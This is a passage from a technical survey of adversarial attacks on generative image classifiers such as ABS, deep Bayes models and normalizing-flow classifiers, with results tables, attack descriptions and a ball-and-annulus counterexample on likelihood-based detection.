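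The Latent Descent attack exploits the structure of ABS instead:

1. Find the wrong class with the highest score, and its best copy of the current image.
2. Move the image 1% of the way towards that copy.
3. Repeat until the label changes.
4. Use a binary search to locate the point on the last step where the label changed, and then another between that point and the original image, to make the perturbation as small as possible.

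Latent Descent follows the gradient of the wrong class's score but ignores the right class's. By the envelope theorem, the gradient of s_c at the best code is (G_c(z) − x) / σ², which points from the image to the copy, the direction in which Latent Descent moves. An attack that used both gradients would move in the direction G_c − G_y, from the right class's copy towards the wrong one's, which is the shortest way to a tie if the two copies stay the same. DeepFool with estimated gradients approximates that direction. It was the strongest single L2 attack on ABS, with a median distance of 2.4, compared with 2.6 for the Boundary Attack and 2.7 for Latent Descent.

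### Results

The table gives the median adversarial distance under all attacks combined and the robust accuracy at a fixed budget. A CNN is a convolutional neural network, the standard design for images. The binary CNN is an ordinary CNN that binarises its input in both training and testing. The nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training image.

| Model | Clean accuracy | L2 median / accuracy at 1.5 | L∞ median / accuracy at 0.3 | L0 median / accuracy at 12 pixels |
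|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Binary CNN | 98.5% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |

ABS was clearly the most robust model in L2, and ABS and Binary ABS were the most robust in L0. ABS was weak in L∞. No single model was best in all three norms, but Schott and colleagues counted ABS and Binary ABS together when they described the approach as state of the art in each.

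The nearest-neighbour classifier had the second-best accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5. ABS is similar in principle, but it compares the input with every image that a decoder can produce, not just with stored training images. This may explain part of its L2 robustness, since it labels an image by L2 distance, which is what the attack budget limits.

Individual attacks often overestimated robustness. The Boundary Attack found a median L2 distance of 1.4 for Mądry and colleagues' network, whereas they had reported one above 5. At the 1.5 budget, Binary ABS still classified 97% of images correctly under Latent Descent, an attack designed for ABS models, but only 41% under DeepFool with estimated gradients and 39% under all attacks together.

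The L∞ results for ABS showed none of the usual signs of gradient masking. With estimated gradients, single-step FGSM left 34% of images correctly classified and the iterated version left 13%. Transfer attacks were weaker and left 73%. These results are less informative about L2, where the numerical attacks may still have missed smaller perturbations.

The mean certified L2 radius is 0.69, less than a third of the median attack distance of 2.3. In L∞, the corresponding figures are 0.06 and 0.23. The true robustness lies somewhere in between, and the evidence for 80% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5 is almost entirely that the attacks failed.

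Some of the gap comes from pessimistic assumptions in the derivation. It keeps the right class's code fixed after the attack instead of searching for a better one, and it uses the wrong class's nearest image without counting the penalty for its code. It also assumes that one perturbation can point straight away from the right class's copy and straight towards the wrong class's. In the example with distances of 4 and 1.6, if the directions from the image to the two copies are at right angles, the copies are 4.31 apart, and the image has to move 1.56, not 1.2, before it is equally close to both. Schott and colleagues noted that a bound using one perturbation for both classes might be tighter.

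They also reported that the changes in the L2 adversarial images for ABS were clearly visible, and that the images often looked like something between the original digit and the one ABS predicted. They showed randomly chosen examples from each class but did not ask human viewers to judge them.

### What binarisation explains

Binarisation accounts for most of Binary ABS's robustness in L∞. Changing a pure black pixel by 0.3 has no effect because the pixel stays below the 0.5 threshold. Only pixels that were already grey, mostly at the edges of strokes, can cross it. A plain CNN with binarised input kept 64% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3, and its median distance of 0.34 equalled that of Mądry and colleagues' network. Binary ABS kept 77%, so the generative model added 13 percentage points. Without binarisation, ABS kept only 8%.

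Binarisation made ABS less robust in L2. The median distance fell from 2.3 to 1.3 because an attacker only has to move a black pixel to 0.5 for the model to treat it as white. Grey pixels near this threshold need even smaller changes. Schott and colleagues took advantage of the threshold by setting every changed pixel to exactly 0.5 or back to its original value, which made the perturbations smaller without affecting the model's decision.

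Binarisation alone cannot explain the L0 results. The median adversarial perturbation changed 11 pixels for the binary CNN, close to the 9 for an ordinary CNN, but 22 for ABS without binarisation and 36 for Binary ABS. However, nearly all of the L0 evidence came from the Pointwise Attack, and a stronger attack soon lowered the figures.

### Stronger sparse attacks

Random search works well when the attacker may change only a few pixels. The attack in *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) starts by setting a fixed number of random pixels to extreme values. At each step it moves some of the changes to new positions with new random values, and it keeps the result only if this narrows the gap between the scores of the right class and the highest-scoring wrong class. It moves fewer pixels as the search goes on. The Pointwise Attack can only remove changes from its initial noise,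 so it never tries new positions.

Sparse-RS needs the model's scores but not its gradients, so the lack of gradients in ABS does not hinder it. It also outperformed gradient-based attacks on ordinary networks. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L2 attacks, it caused errors on 85.7% of images by changing 24 pixels, compared with 68.7% for a version of PGD adapted to L0. Croce and colleagues tested the ABS models on 100 MNIST images with a limit of 12 changed pixels and found them less robust than researchers had believed.

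In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) found that Sparse-RS, with 12 pixels, reduced the accuracy of ABS to 45%, compared with the 78% that Schott and colleagues had reported. When they also let the attacker set pixels to values above 1, the normal maximum, accuracy fell to 0%.

The way ABS scores images explains the fall to zero. Suppose the right class's copy has a value of 0.1 at some pixel and the wrong class's copy has 0.9. If both copies stay the same, raising that pixel by t narrows the gap between the two squared distances by 2t × 0.8 = 1.6t. Turning one such pixel from black to white therefore narrows the gap by 1.6, so nine are enough to close the gap of 16 − 2.56 = 13.44 in the earlier example. A single pixel with a value of 8.4 would also close it. Because a pixel's effect grows without limit as its value rises, a few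 extreme values can outweigh the rest of the image.

An image with pixels brighter than white is not valid, and a system could clip such values, so the 45% is the more relevant figure for digit recognition. Beliaev and colleagues also had in mind inputs such as malware-detection features, where an attacker can change only a few entries but may change them by large amounts. Their own defence discards the largest and smallest terms from each sum in the network's first layer, so that a few extreme inputs cannot dominate the result. Binarisation would also block pixels brighter than white, since it turns every value above 0.5 into 1.

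### Comparisons across norms

Adversarial training can also cover several norms at once. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares such networks with the ABS models on MNIST. Under the Boundary Attack, three networks trained against several norms kept 71.8% to 73.6% accuracy, while a network trained only against L∞ attacks kept 18.2%. The paper lists ABS at 83% and Binary ABS at 91%.

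*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* takes those two numbers directly from Schott and colleagues and treats them as upper bounds, because it did not attack the ABS models again. It also uses their L0 results as a rough estimate of robustness in L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. The Boundary Attack result overstates the robustness of Binary ABS in particular, since the full set of L2 attacks had already cut its accuracy to 39%. The comparison therefore provides no new evidence that ABS is robust.

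For L2 and L∞, no published attack on ABS seems to improve on Schott and colleagues' own, even though they promised to release the trained model for others to test. The L2 median of 2.3 is therefore more unchallenged than confirmed. The L0 figures looked equally solid until someone applied a better attack, which is a reason for caution.

### Invariance-based adversarial examples

All these tests assume that a change within the budget does not change the true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a small change alters an input's true class but not the model's answer. If someone adds a bar to a 1 so that people read a 7, a model that still answers 1 is wrong, but robust accuracy counts its answer as correct if the change is within the budget.

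Tramèr and colleagues produced small perturbations of this kind against leading adversarially trained and certified models. The models were robust to the changes, in some cases provably, yet human labellers assigned the altered images to a different class. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models less accurate on invariance-based ones. They traced the problem partly to standard data sets, which contain features that predict the label and are very hard to change. A classifier that relies on these features can ignore a change that matters to people.

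Part of the L∞ robustness of the binary CNN and Binary ABS on MNIST consists of ignoring changes that people would notice. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.3 can draw a grey bar of brightness 0.3 on the black background beside a 1. People can see the bar, and some may read the digit as a 7. Binarisation turns the bar back to black, so the model receives the same input as before.

ABS without binarisation has less of this built-in insensitivity, because any change to a pixel alters the image's distances to all ten copies. Unlike adversarial training, its training doesn't push it to give the same answer throughout a fixed region around each image. The adversarial images that looked like a mixture of two digits suggest that its label often changes at about the point where a person might start to hesitate. A larger median distance would not necessarily be better, since a large enough change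 turns one digit into another.

### Beyond MNIST

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that Binary ABS is suited only to greyscale images and that plain ABS is weak in L∞. An ABS model for natural photographs would therefore lack the binarisation that supplied most of the L∞ robustness on digits.

The search also takes more computation as the number of classes grows. With 8,000 trial codes per class, a data set with 1,000 classes would need eight million for a single image, before any gradient steps. Natural photographs vary much more than digits, and an eight-number code cannot describe them in much detail. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that one VAE per class scales neither to many classes nor to complex images. They suggested using faster and better generative models, an idea later used in E-ABS and other classifiers. In their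 preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, ABS classified only 54% of unaltered test images correctly.

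## 2018–2020: Deep Bayes classifiers and the adaptive attack on them

Li and colleagues developed deep Bayes classifiers at the same time as Schott and colleagues developed ABS, and both groups hoped that a model of each class would resist off-manifold images. Deep Bayes replaces the long search in ABS with ten codes per class proposed by a trained encoder, which made it fast enough to try on CIFAR-10. But this makes every decision depend on the encoder, which ABS uses only in training.

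### How the models factor p(x, z, y)

Each model describes an image x, its label y and a hidden code z, which has 64 numbers for MNIST. The joint probability p(x, z, y) can be written as a product of simpler distributions in several ways, and each way makes a different assumption about how labelled images arise. Li and colleagues tested seven. These three show the main differences:

GFZ: p(x, z, y) = p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z, y)

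GBZ: p(x, z, y) = p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z)

DBX: p(x, z, y) = p(x) p(z|x) p(y|z)

GFZ draws a code, then a label that depends on the code, then an image that depends on both. GBZ leaves the label out of the last step, so the label and the image are connected only through the code. The B stands for this bottleneck, and the F stands for fully connected. The first letter shows whether the model is generative or discriminative, and the last letter names the variable that comes first. Two other generative models, GFY and GBY, start from the label and draw the code from a distribution specific to that class. ABS has the same structure as GFY.

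DBX is a discriminative classifier that compresses the image into a random code and predicts the label from the code alone. Because p(x) is the same for every label, it cancels from the label probabilities, and DBX gives no measure of how typical an image is of the data. DBX is a useful control because it has a random code and a bottleneck but no generative model.

### Classifying with ten codes

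To score class c, a generative classifier needs p(x, y_c), which is an integral over all possible codes. Almost all codes fit a given image badly and add nothing to the integral. Deep Bayes therefore uses importance sampling. The encoder q receives the image and the candidate label and proposes ten codes that are likely to matter, and the score corrects for having drawn them more often than the model itself would:

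s_c(x) = log [ (1/10) Σₖ p(x, zₖ, y_c) / q(zₖ|x, y_c) ], with each zₖ drawn from q(z|x, y_c)

A softmax over the ten class scores gives the probabilities. For GBZ, the logarithm of each term in the sum has four parts:

log p(x|z) + log p(y_c|z) + log p(z) − log q(z|x, y_c)

The four parts measure how well the code reproduces the image, how well it predicts the candidate label, how common the code is, and how much probability the encoder gave it. Only the second part compares the code with the label directly. If the encoder produces similar codes whichever label it receives, the other three parts are nearly equal for every class and almost cancel in the softmax. Suppose they add up to −100 for both 3 and 8, while log p(y|z) is −0.1 for 3 and −7 for 8. The odds in favour of 3 are then about 1,000 to 1, entirely because of p(y|z). In that case GBZ classifies almost as DBX does, and its model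 of the image contributes little.

### Three detectors

Li and colleagues also used the generative model to reject suspicious inputs. They reasoned that if a classifier labels an altered cat as a dog, either the image is ambiguous or a perfect model would find it an unusually improbable dog. They proposed three tests:

- **Marginal detection** rejects x if −log p(x) is too high, meaning that the image is unlikely under every class.
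- **Logit detection** rejects x if −log p(x, y) is too high for the predicted label y.
- **Divergence detection** compares the predicted class probabilities with the average probabilities for training images of that class, usually by KL divergence, and rejects x if they differ too much.

Marginal and logit detection need a model of the images, but divergence detection works with any classifier. For each detector, they chose a threshold that rejected 5% of clean training images. They argued that their detectors had an advantage over adding a separate generative model to an ordinary classifier, because their classifier and detector shared one model of the data, so an attacker could not exploit differences between the two.

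### Results under standard attacks

Li and colleagues attacked the classifiers on MNIST and on a two-class task, telling aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10. For the second task they used only the 1,577 test images that every model had classified correctly, so each model started at 100% accuracy. The white-box attacks were PGD and the momentum iterative method, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step. For the black-box attack, they trained a substitute network on the classifier's predictions and transferred PGD images from it. The table gives accuracy under attack with L∞ budgets up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the two-class task.

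| Model | MNIST: PGD | MNIST: momentum | MNIST: black-box PGD | Two-class: PGD | Two-class: momentum | Two-class: black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 7.7% | 9.0% | 61.9% | 21.8% | 15.2% | 68.4% |
| GFY | 5.5% | 6.7% | 56.4% | 25.8% | 16.5% | 70.1% |
| GBZ | 30.8% | 5.0% | 66.8% | 65.6% | 37.6% | 79.5% |
| GBY | 8.9% | 1.5% | 68.5% | 25.2% | 14.4% | 68.0% |

On the two-class task, the generative models were clearly more robust than DBX and a dropout BNN, which kept 0.7% and 1.0% accuracy respectively under PGD. The MNIST results were weaker. Under the momentum attack at ε = 0.3, DBX kept 19.7% accuracy, more than any generative model. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had kept over 89% at the same ε.

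GBZ's accuracy on MNIST was 30.8% under PGD but 5.0% under the momentum attack, although the two white-box attacks have the same objective and differ only in how they take their steps. PGD had evidently stopped well short of the worst case, and the momentum attack may not have reached it either.

Detection also worked better on digits. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, logit detection caught 91.5% of the PGD images that fooled GBZ. At ε = 0.1 on the two-class natural-image task, it caught 17.0%, although the changes were visible. Li and colleagues attributed the weaker result to their likelihood, which compares images pixel by pixel and is poorly suited to natural images. Many of the digits that the Carlini-Wagner attack produced against the generative models were ambiguous, such as a 4 that looked somewhat like a 9.

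On the full ten-class CIFAR-10 task, GFZ and GFY classified fewer than half of the unaltered test images correctly. Li and colleagues therefore trained deep Bayes classifiers on internal features φ(x) instead of pixels, taking the features from an ordinary VGG16 network with 93.59% accuracy. This raised clean accuracy to around 90%. Under PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.01, VGG16 was 18.8% accurate, while DBX and GBZ, using features from the ninth convolutional layer, were 24.0% and 61.1% accurate. At 0.05, GBZ's accuracy fell to 24.2% and VGG16's to zero.

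### The argument against gradient masking

Li and colleagues checked for gradient masking by testing whether attacks that do not use the classifier's gradients did better than PGD. Transfer attacks and SPSA both did much worse, as the table shows for transfer attacks. SPSA estimates the gradient from changes in the logits under random perturbations, and they used 2,000 samples per estimate. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, GBZ kept 79.0% accuracy under SPSA and 29.7% under PGD. The researchers concluded that gradient masking was unlikely to explain the robustness. In their slides for the 2019 conference, they answered the question in the paper's title with "Yes (when you have a good generative model)".

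Li and colleagues did not claim robustness to every attack, and they noted that researchers had designed most existing attacks for discriminative networks. They also warned that an attacker might fool the model built on VGG features by finding a tiny change to the pixels that moves the features close to those of a wrong class.

### Attacking the classifier and detector together

An appendix describes an adaptive attack on MNIST at ε = 0.2, modelled on Carlini and Wagner's attacks on the uncertainty and density detectors. It sums the loss over several draws of the random codes and adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for being detected. The last column of the table is the share of images that GBZ misclassified times the share of those that logit detection missed.

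| Attack on GBZ | Correctly classified | Successful attacks detected | Wrong and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PGD | 57.4% | 66.3% | 14.4% |
| Random codes included, λ = 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6.0% |
| λ = 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 16.7% |
| λ = 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| λ = 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8.4% |

The attack's best setting got more than a fifth of the images past both the classifier and the detector, although Li and colleagues concluded that the attack could not defeat both at once, because a lower detection rate came with higher accuracy. The first two rows also show that the main white-box results overestimated robustness, since including the random codes cut accuracy by 22 percentage points at the same budget.

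On the two-class task, the version of the attack aimed at logit detection reduced GBY's accuracy to 29.2%. Logit detection caught only 1.8% of the successful attacks, so about 70% of the images were misclassified and undetected. Divergence detection, which this version did not target, still caught 45%. Changing λ over a wide range made almost no difference. Li and colleagues conjectured that the attack kept finding the same "hole", a region near the model's manifold to which the model wrongly assigned high density.

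### What Tramèr and colleagues did

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, most of which had already faced adaptive attacks, and reduced the accuracy of all of them substantially below the reported figures. For deep Bayes, they evaluated GBZ, the most robust model, and divergence detection, the best detector. They used the common L∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

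They worked from the released code and ignored the theory behind it. For each class, the code runs an encoder that gives the mean and spread of a Gaussian, draws ten codes, and passes each through two decoders, one that rebuilds the image and one that predicts the label. It then computes four numbers for each code and combines them into a score:

score = −L_recons − L_CE + log prior − log posterior

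Here L_recons is the squared error of the reconstructed image, and L_CE is the cross-entropy between the predicted label and the candidate class, which equals −log p(y_c|z). The prior and posterior terms correspond to p(z) and q(z|x, y_c). The logit for the class is the logarithm of the mean of the ten exponentiated scores.

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that all four terms mattered equally, and expected an attack on one of them to be easier to optimise. More PGD steps and more random samples did not help at first, but a much cruder attack, using random perturbations with many restarts, reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 50% after a few thousand attempts.

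With only ten codes, the scores varied so much from run to run that the model misclassified even an unaltered test image 5% to 10% of the time, so the random perturbations were not the cause of the errors. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the model misclassified it. If each attempt fails independently with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Drawing more codes would fix this but slow classification.

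They then looked for adversarial images that fool the model on most runs. When they compared the four terms across classes, only L_CE varied enough to matter. The model of the image, which was supposed to provide the robustness, therefore had almost no influence on the label.

Their attack used ordinary PGD to raise L_CE for the true class, with EOT over 100 codes instead of ten. When the unchanged model classified the resulting images with ten codes, its accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Although the attack ignored the detector, divergence detection caught only 20% of the MNIST images and 10% of the CIFAR-10 images.

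To evade the detector as well, Tramèr and colleagues first tried to minimise the KL divergence directly, which was slow and did not work. They then used a feature adversary, an image that a small change has given the same internal representation as an unaltered image of another class. Matching the output of the label decoder fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier and detector together 99% of the time. A simpler version matched the VGG features:

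minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(x_t)‖²

where x_t is a clean image from another class. This succeeded every time. Because the classifier and all three detectors see only φ(x), an image with matching features looks normal to each of them. It is the weakness that Li and colleagues had described.

On MNIST, each adversarial image succeeded about 90% of the time. The remaining failures may be unavoidable, since the model also misclassified clean digits about 10% of the time. To check this, Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random seed, which did not change the model's accuracy, and stopped PGD as soon as the image fooled both the classifier and the detector. The attack then succeeded on every image.

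These results refute the robustness claims for GBZ and for divergence detection. They do not cover marginal or logit detection on MNIST, which had looked strong, or the other generative models. GFY and GBY have no label decoder, so an attack on L_CE does not apply to them, but the momentum attack had already reduced both to under 7% on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether their methods would work on ABS, which also has no label decoder.

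### Why the masking checks missed the weakness

Li and colleagues compared attacks with one another, which can identify the strongest attack but can't show that it is strong. A transfer attack works well only if the substitute model closely resembles the target, and an ordinary convolutional network is very different from GBZ. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%, such as the 30.8% claimed for GBZ on MNIST.

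SPSA queries the target itself, but it estimates each gradient from small differences between logits that change from run to run, so the random variation that disturbed PGD probably disturbed SPSA more. PGD, SPSA and the transfer attacks all targeted the classifier's combined output, and none tested whether a single term decided the label.

Other results in the appendix showed two of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had listed. At ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every MNIST digit into a uniform grey square, yet GBZ kept 11.6% accuracy under PGD. On CIFAR-10 with VGG features, doubling the budget from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced GBZ's accuracy under the momentum attack only from 24.1% to 22.6%, although PGD reduced it to 2.3% at the larger budget. Li and colleagues tested an extreme budget only on DBX, whose accuracy fell to zero at ε = 0.9. Their checks did not include random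 sampling, which is how Tramèr and colleagues found the problem.

These five signs help to detect masking, but a defence can have none of them and still depend on it. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) showed this for Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside the network. The defence had none of the signs but was still vulnerable to EOT.

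### Information bottlenecks and later models

The control model, DBX, also had a precursor in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), which introduced a classifier that compresses the image into a random code. In one test, the attacker tried to make the classifier label 30 images as soccer balls. The attack always succeeded against ordinary networks but failed on 13 images against the bottleneck model. Li and colleagues also found that a narrow bottleneck helped DBX. Under FGSM at ε = 0.3 on MNIST, DBX kept 76.4% accuracy with a code of 16 numbers and 20.1% with a code of 128. GBZ showed no clear trend with code size.

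*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) repeated such tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bottleneck models again did much better than the baseline under FGSM, but diagnostic tests indicated that this was mainly due to gradient masking. The DBX results fit this explanation, since the 64-number version kept 58.1% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3 but only 6.0% under PGD.

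Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, built deep CAMA, a latent-variable classifier with a variable for manipulation of the input, separate from the label and the other causes of the image. They reported that it handled unseen manipulations better than discriminative networks did. *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) treats the adversarial perturbation as a variable of this kind and gives the generative classifier both the original image and features from a pretrained network. An obvious adaptive attack on this design would be to match the pretrained features to those of another class, although the attacker would also have to fool the part that uses the pixels.

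## 2019–2020: Why class-conditional likelihoods fail on natural images

Deep Bayes had trouble with CIFAR-10, but it was unclear whether the cause was the generative approach or a weak image model and an unreliable ten-code estimate. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) removed the second possibility by using normalizing flows, which give an image's exact likelihood without an encoder or random codes. These classifiers still failed on CIFAR-10, for reasons that apply to most generative classifiers trained by maximum likelihood.

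### What a label is worth in bits

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a code of the same size. Because f is invertible, the density of the image follows from the density of its code:

log p(x|y) = log p(f(x)|y) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The determinant measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Fetaya and colleagues used a version of Glow, a flow designed for images, and gave each class its own Gaussian distribution over codes. The determinant is the same for every class, so the predicted label depends only on which Gaussian fits the code best.

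Maximum likelihood training minimises the average of −log p(x, y), which has two parts:

E[−log p(x, y)] = E[−log p(x)] + E[−log p(y|x)]

The first part is the number of bits needed to encode the image, about 10,750 for a CIFAR-10 image at about 3.5 bits for each of its 3,072 values. The second part is the number needed to encode the label, which is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for a model that ignores the image and gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. Learning to classify perfectly would therefore reduce the total by only 0.03% compared with guessing. A confident mistake can add far more than 3.3 bits, with no upper limit, so a model that spreads its probability across classes loses little and avoids that risk.

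This accounting explains why, in earlier work, giving a generative model the label did not improve its likelihood and sometimes made it slightly worse.

Fetaya and colleagues trained three versions of their classifier, one of them on likelihood alone. The reweighted version minimised −log p(x|y)/D − log p(y|x), where D is the number of pixel values, so on CIFAR-10 the label term has about 3,000 times the weight of the likelihood term. The split version also gave the label extra weight, but reserved a few of the code's dimensions for it.

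| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Reweighted | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Split | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

On CIFAR-10, the split version was 27 percentage points more accurate, but its likelihood was worse by 0.06 bits per dimension. Over an image's 3,072 values, that comes to about 184 bits, whereas the label carries at most 3.3 bits. Maximum likelihood would therefore select the unsplit model, even though it misclassifies 43% of the images.

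PixelCNN++, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, showed the same trade-off between likelihood and accuracy as the flows. Trained on likelihood alone, it reached 3.05 bits per dimension, better than any of the flows, but classified only 25.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Giving the label more weight in training raised accuracy to 85.8% but worsened the likelihood to 3.34 bits per dimension.

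Other repairs did not help much. Fetaya and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with distributions that tolerate outliers better, softened the training labels, and tried to combine the flow with a generative adversarial network, which was very hard to train. Their best flow still performed well below the ordinary VGG16 network that Li and colleagues used.

### Likelihood as an outlier detector

A generative classifier with mediocre accuracy could still be useful if it could detect and reject inputs unlike its training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, had already cast doubt on this for models trained without labels. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, and measured the likelihood of photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The model averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images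 and 2.389 on the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the average house number had a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher than the average CIFAR-10 test image.

VAEs and PixelCNN behaved in the same way. A Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing images gave MNIST digits a higher likelihood, at 1.833 bits per dimension compared with 2.958 for clothing (lower is more likely). The effect ran in only one direction, since a model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models, a rough form of Bayesian averaging, left the gap almost unchanged.

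Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result by the variance of the data. Summed over pixels, the variances of the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The means are similar, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, closer to the centre of the distribution. Under a standard Gaussian over 3,072 values, for example, data centred at zero with variance s² has an average log-density of a constant minus 3,072 · s²/2. Data with a variance of 0.8 therefore scores 307 nats higher than the Gaussian's own samples, which have a variance of 1. For flows that stretch space equally everywhere, they showed with a second-order approximation that SVHN should score higher whatever the weights. Their experiments matched this prediction, and making images greyer also raised their likelihood.

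Xiao, Zenn and Bamler later found that SVHN's official test images are simpler than its training images, which inflates test likelihoods (*The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, 2023). This may explain part of the SVHN result, but it cannot explain why the clothing model gave higher likelihoods to digits.

Adversarial images at first seemed easier to detect than house numbers. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested a detector that PixelDefend's developers had proposed, which rejects images that a PixelCNN finds improbable. The model gave CIFAR-10 test images 3.02 bits per dimension on average, and a threshold of 4.68 rejected 1% of normal images. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, it caught 99.7% of the adversarial images from an ordinary PGD attack. Uesato and colleagues then added the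 image's negative log-likelihood to the attacker's objective:

minimise J(x′) + λ · [−log p(x′)]

where J becomes negative once the classifier is wrong. The detector caught none of the new images, which were on average more probable under the PixelCNN than the originals.

### Why a wrong label does not look like an outlier

Fetaya and colleagues considered a better argument for generative classifiers. An unconditional model isn't trained to give house numbers a lower likelihood than animals, but a class-conditional model learns to separate cats from dogs. If it classifies well, p(x|cat) must fall as an image becomes more like a dog. An image that an attacker has moved into the wrong class might then have a low likelihood under that class, and a detector could reject it.

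The amount by which it must fall is small. For the right class to have a probability of at least 1 − δ among C classes, its log-likelihood needs to exceed the others by

log C + log((1 − δ)/δ)

With ten classes and δ = 0.00001, the gap is 2.3 + 11.5, or about 14 nats. Fetaya and colleagues give it as "about 6", which is the same quantity in base-10 logarithms. The gap equals about 20 bits, or 0.0065 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. With this gap, the classifier gives the label a probability of 99.999%.

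Likelihoods vary far more between images than between class labels for the same image. Fetaya and colleagues set their CIFAR-10 detector to reject images with a negative log-likelihood above 4 bits per dimension, and 21.4% of the unaltered test images exceeded this threshold. The average for test images was about 3.53. Changing only the label would push an average image over the threshold if the wrong class added 0.47 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 nats in total. The classifier would then have to favour the right class by odds of e¹⁰⁰⁰ to one, which is implausible for a model that misclassifies 16% of test images.

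Fetaya and colleagues confirmed this on real data by comparing each test image's likelihood under its true class with its likelihood under the most probable wrong class. The gap was large enough to decide the label, but the image was not an outlier under the wrong class, so the likelihood could not reveal a false label.

### The ball-and-annulus counterexample

A much better density model might still be robust. *Adversarial Spheres* showed that adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold, but it doesn't rule out this possibility. Its two concentric spheres don't overlap, so any model that misplaces some probability between them has an infinite KL divergence from the truth in one direction. A small divergence in both directions might be enough to guarantee robustness.

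Fetaya and colleagues proved that it is not. Their example has two equally common classes in d dimensions:

- **Class 0** lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1 + Δ, except for a small share λ₁ that is spread evenly through the ball of radius 1.
- **Class 1** lies in a distant shell between radius 2 and radius 3, except for a still smaller share λ₂ in the same ball.

The model fits class 1 perfectly. Its only error is that it spreads the probability for class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ.

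With d = 1,000, Δ = 0.01, λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.001, the larger ball has 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times the volume of the smaller one, because volume grows with the thousandth power of the radius. The model therefore puts only about 1/21,000 of class 0 inside the ball of radius 1, but the true share is 1/100.

This barely affects the overall fit. For class 0, the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model is

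0.01 · ln(0.01 × 21,000) + 0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.99995) ≈ 0.0535 − 0.0099 ≈ 0.044 nats

Class 1 contributes nothing, so the joint divergence is half of this, about 0.02 nats. The reverse divergence is about 0.005 nats. Spread over 1,000 dimensions, the larger figure is 0.00003 bits per dimension, far too small to show in the two decimal places researchers usually report. The model classifies 99.5% of normal points correctly, compared with 99.95% for the best possible classifier.

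An attacker can nevertheless fool it on nearly half the data:

1. Start from a point in the thin shell of class 0, which holds 49.5% of all the data. The model gives the right label with certainty, since class 1 has no probability there.
2. Move the point straight inwards by at most 0.01, until it is just inside the ball. Two random points of class 0 are typically about 1.4 apart, so this is a very small change.
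3. The true class is still 0, with probability 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or 91%.
4. The model gives class 0 a probability of 0.000048 / (0.000048 + 0.001), or under 5%, so it is 95% confident in class 1.
5. The model's density at the new point is about 22 times higher than at the old one, so a detector that looks for improbable inputs has no reason to reject it.

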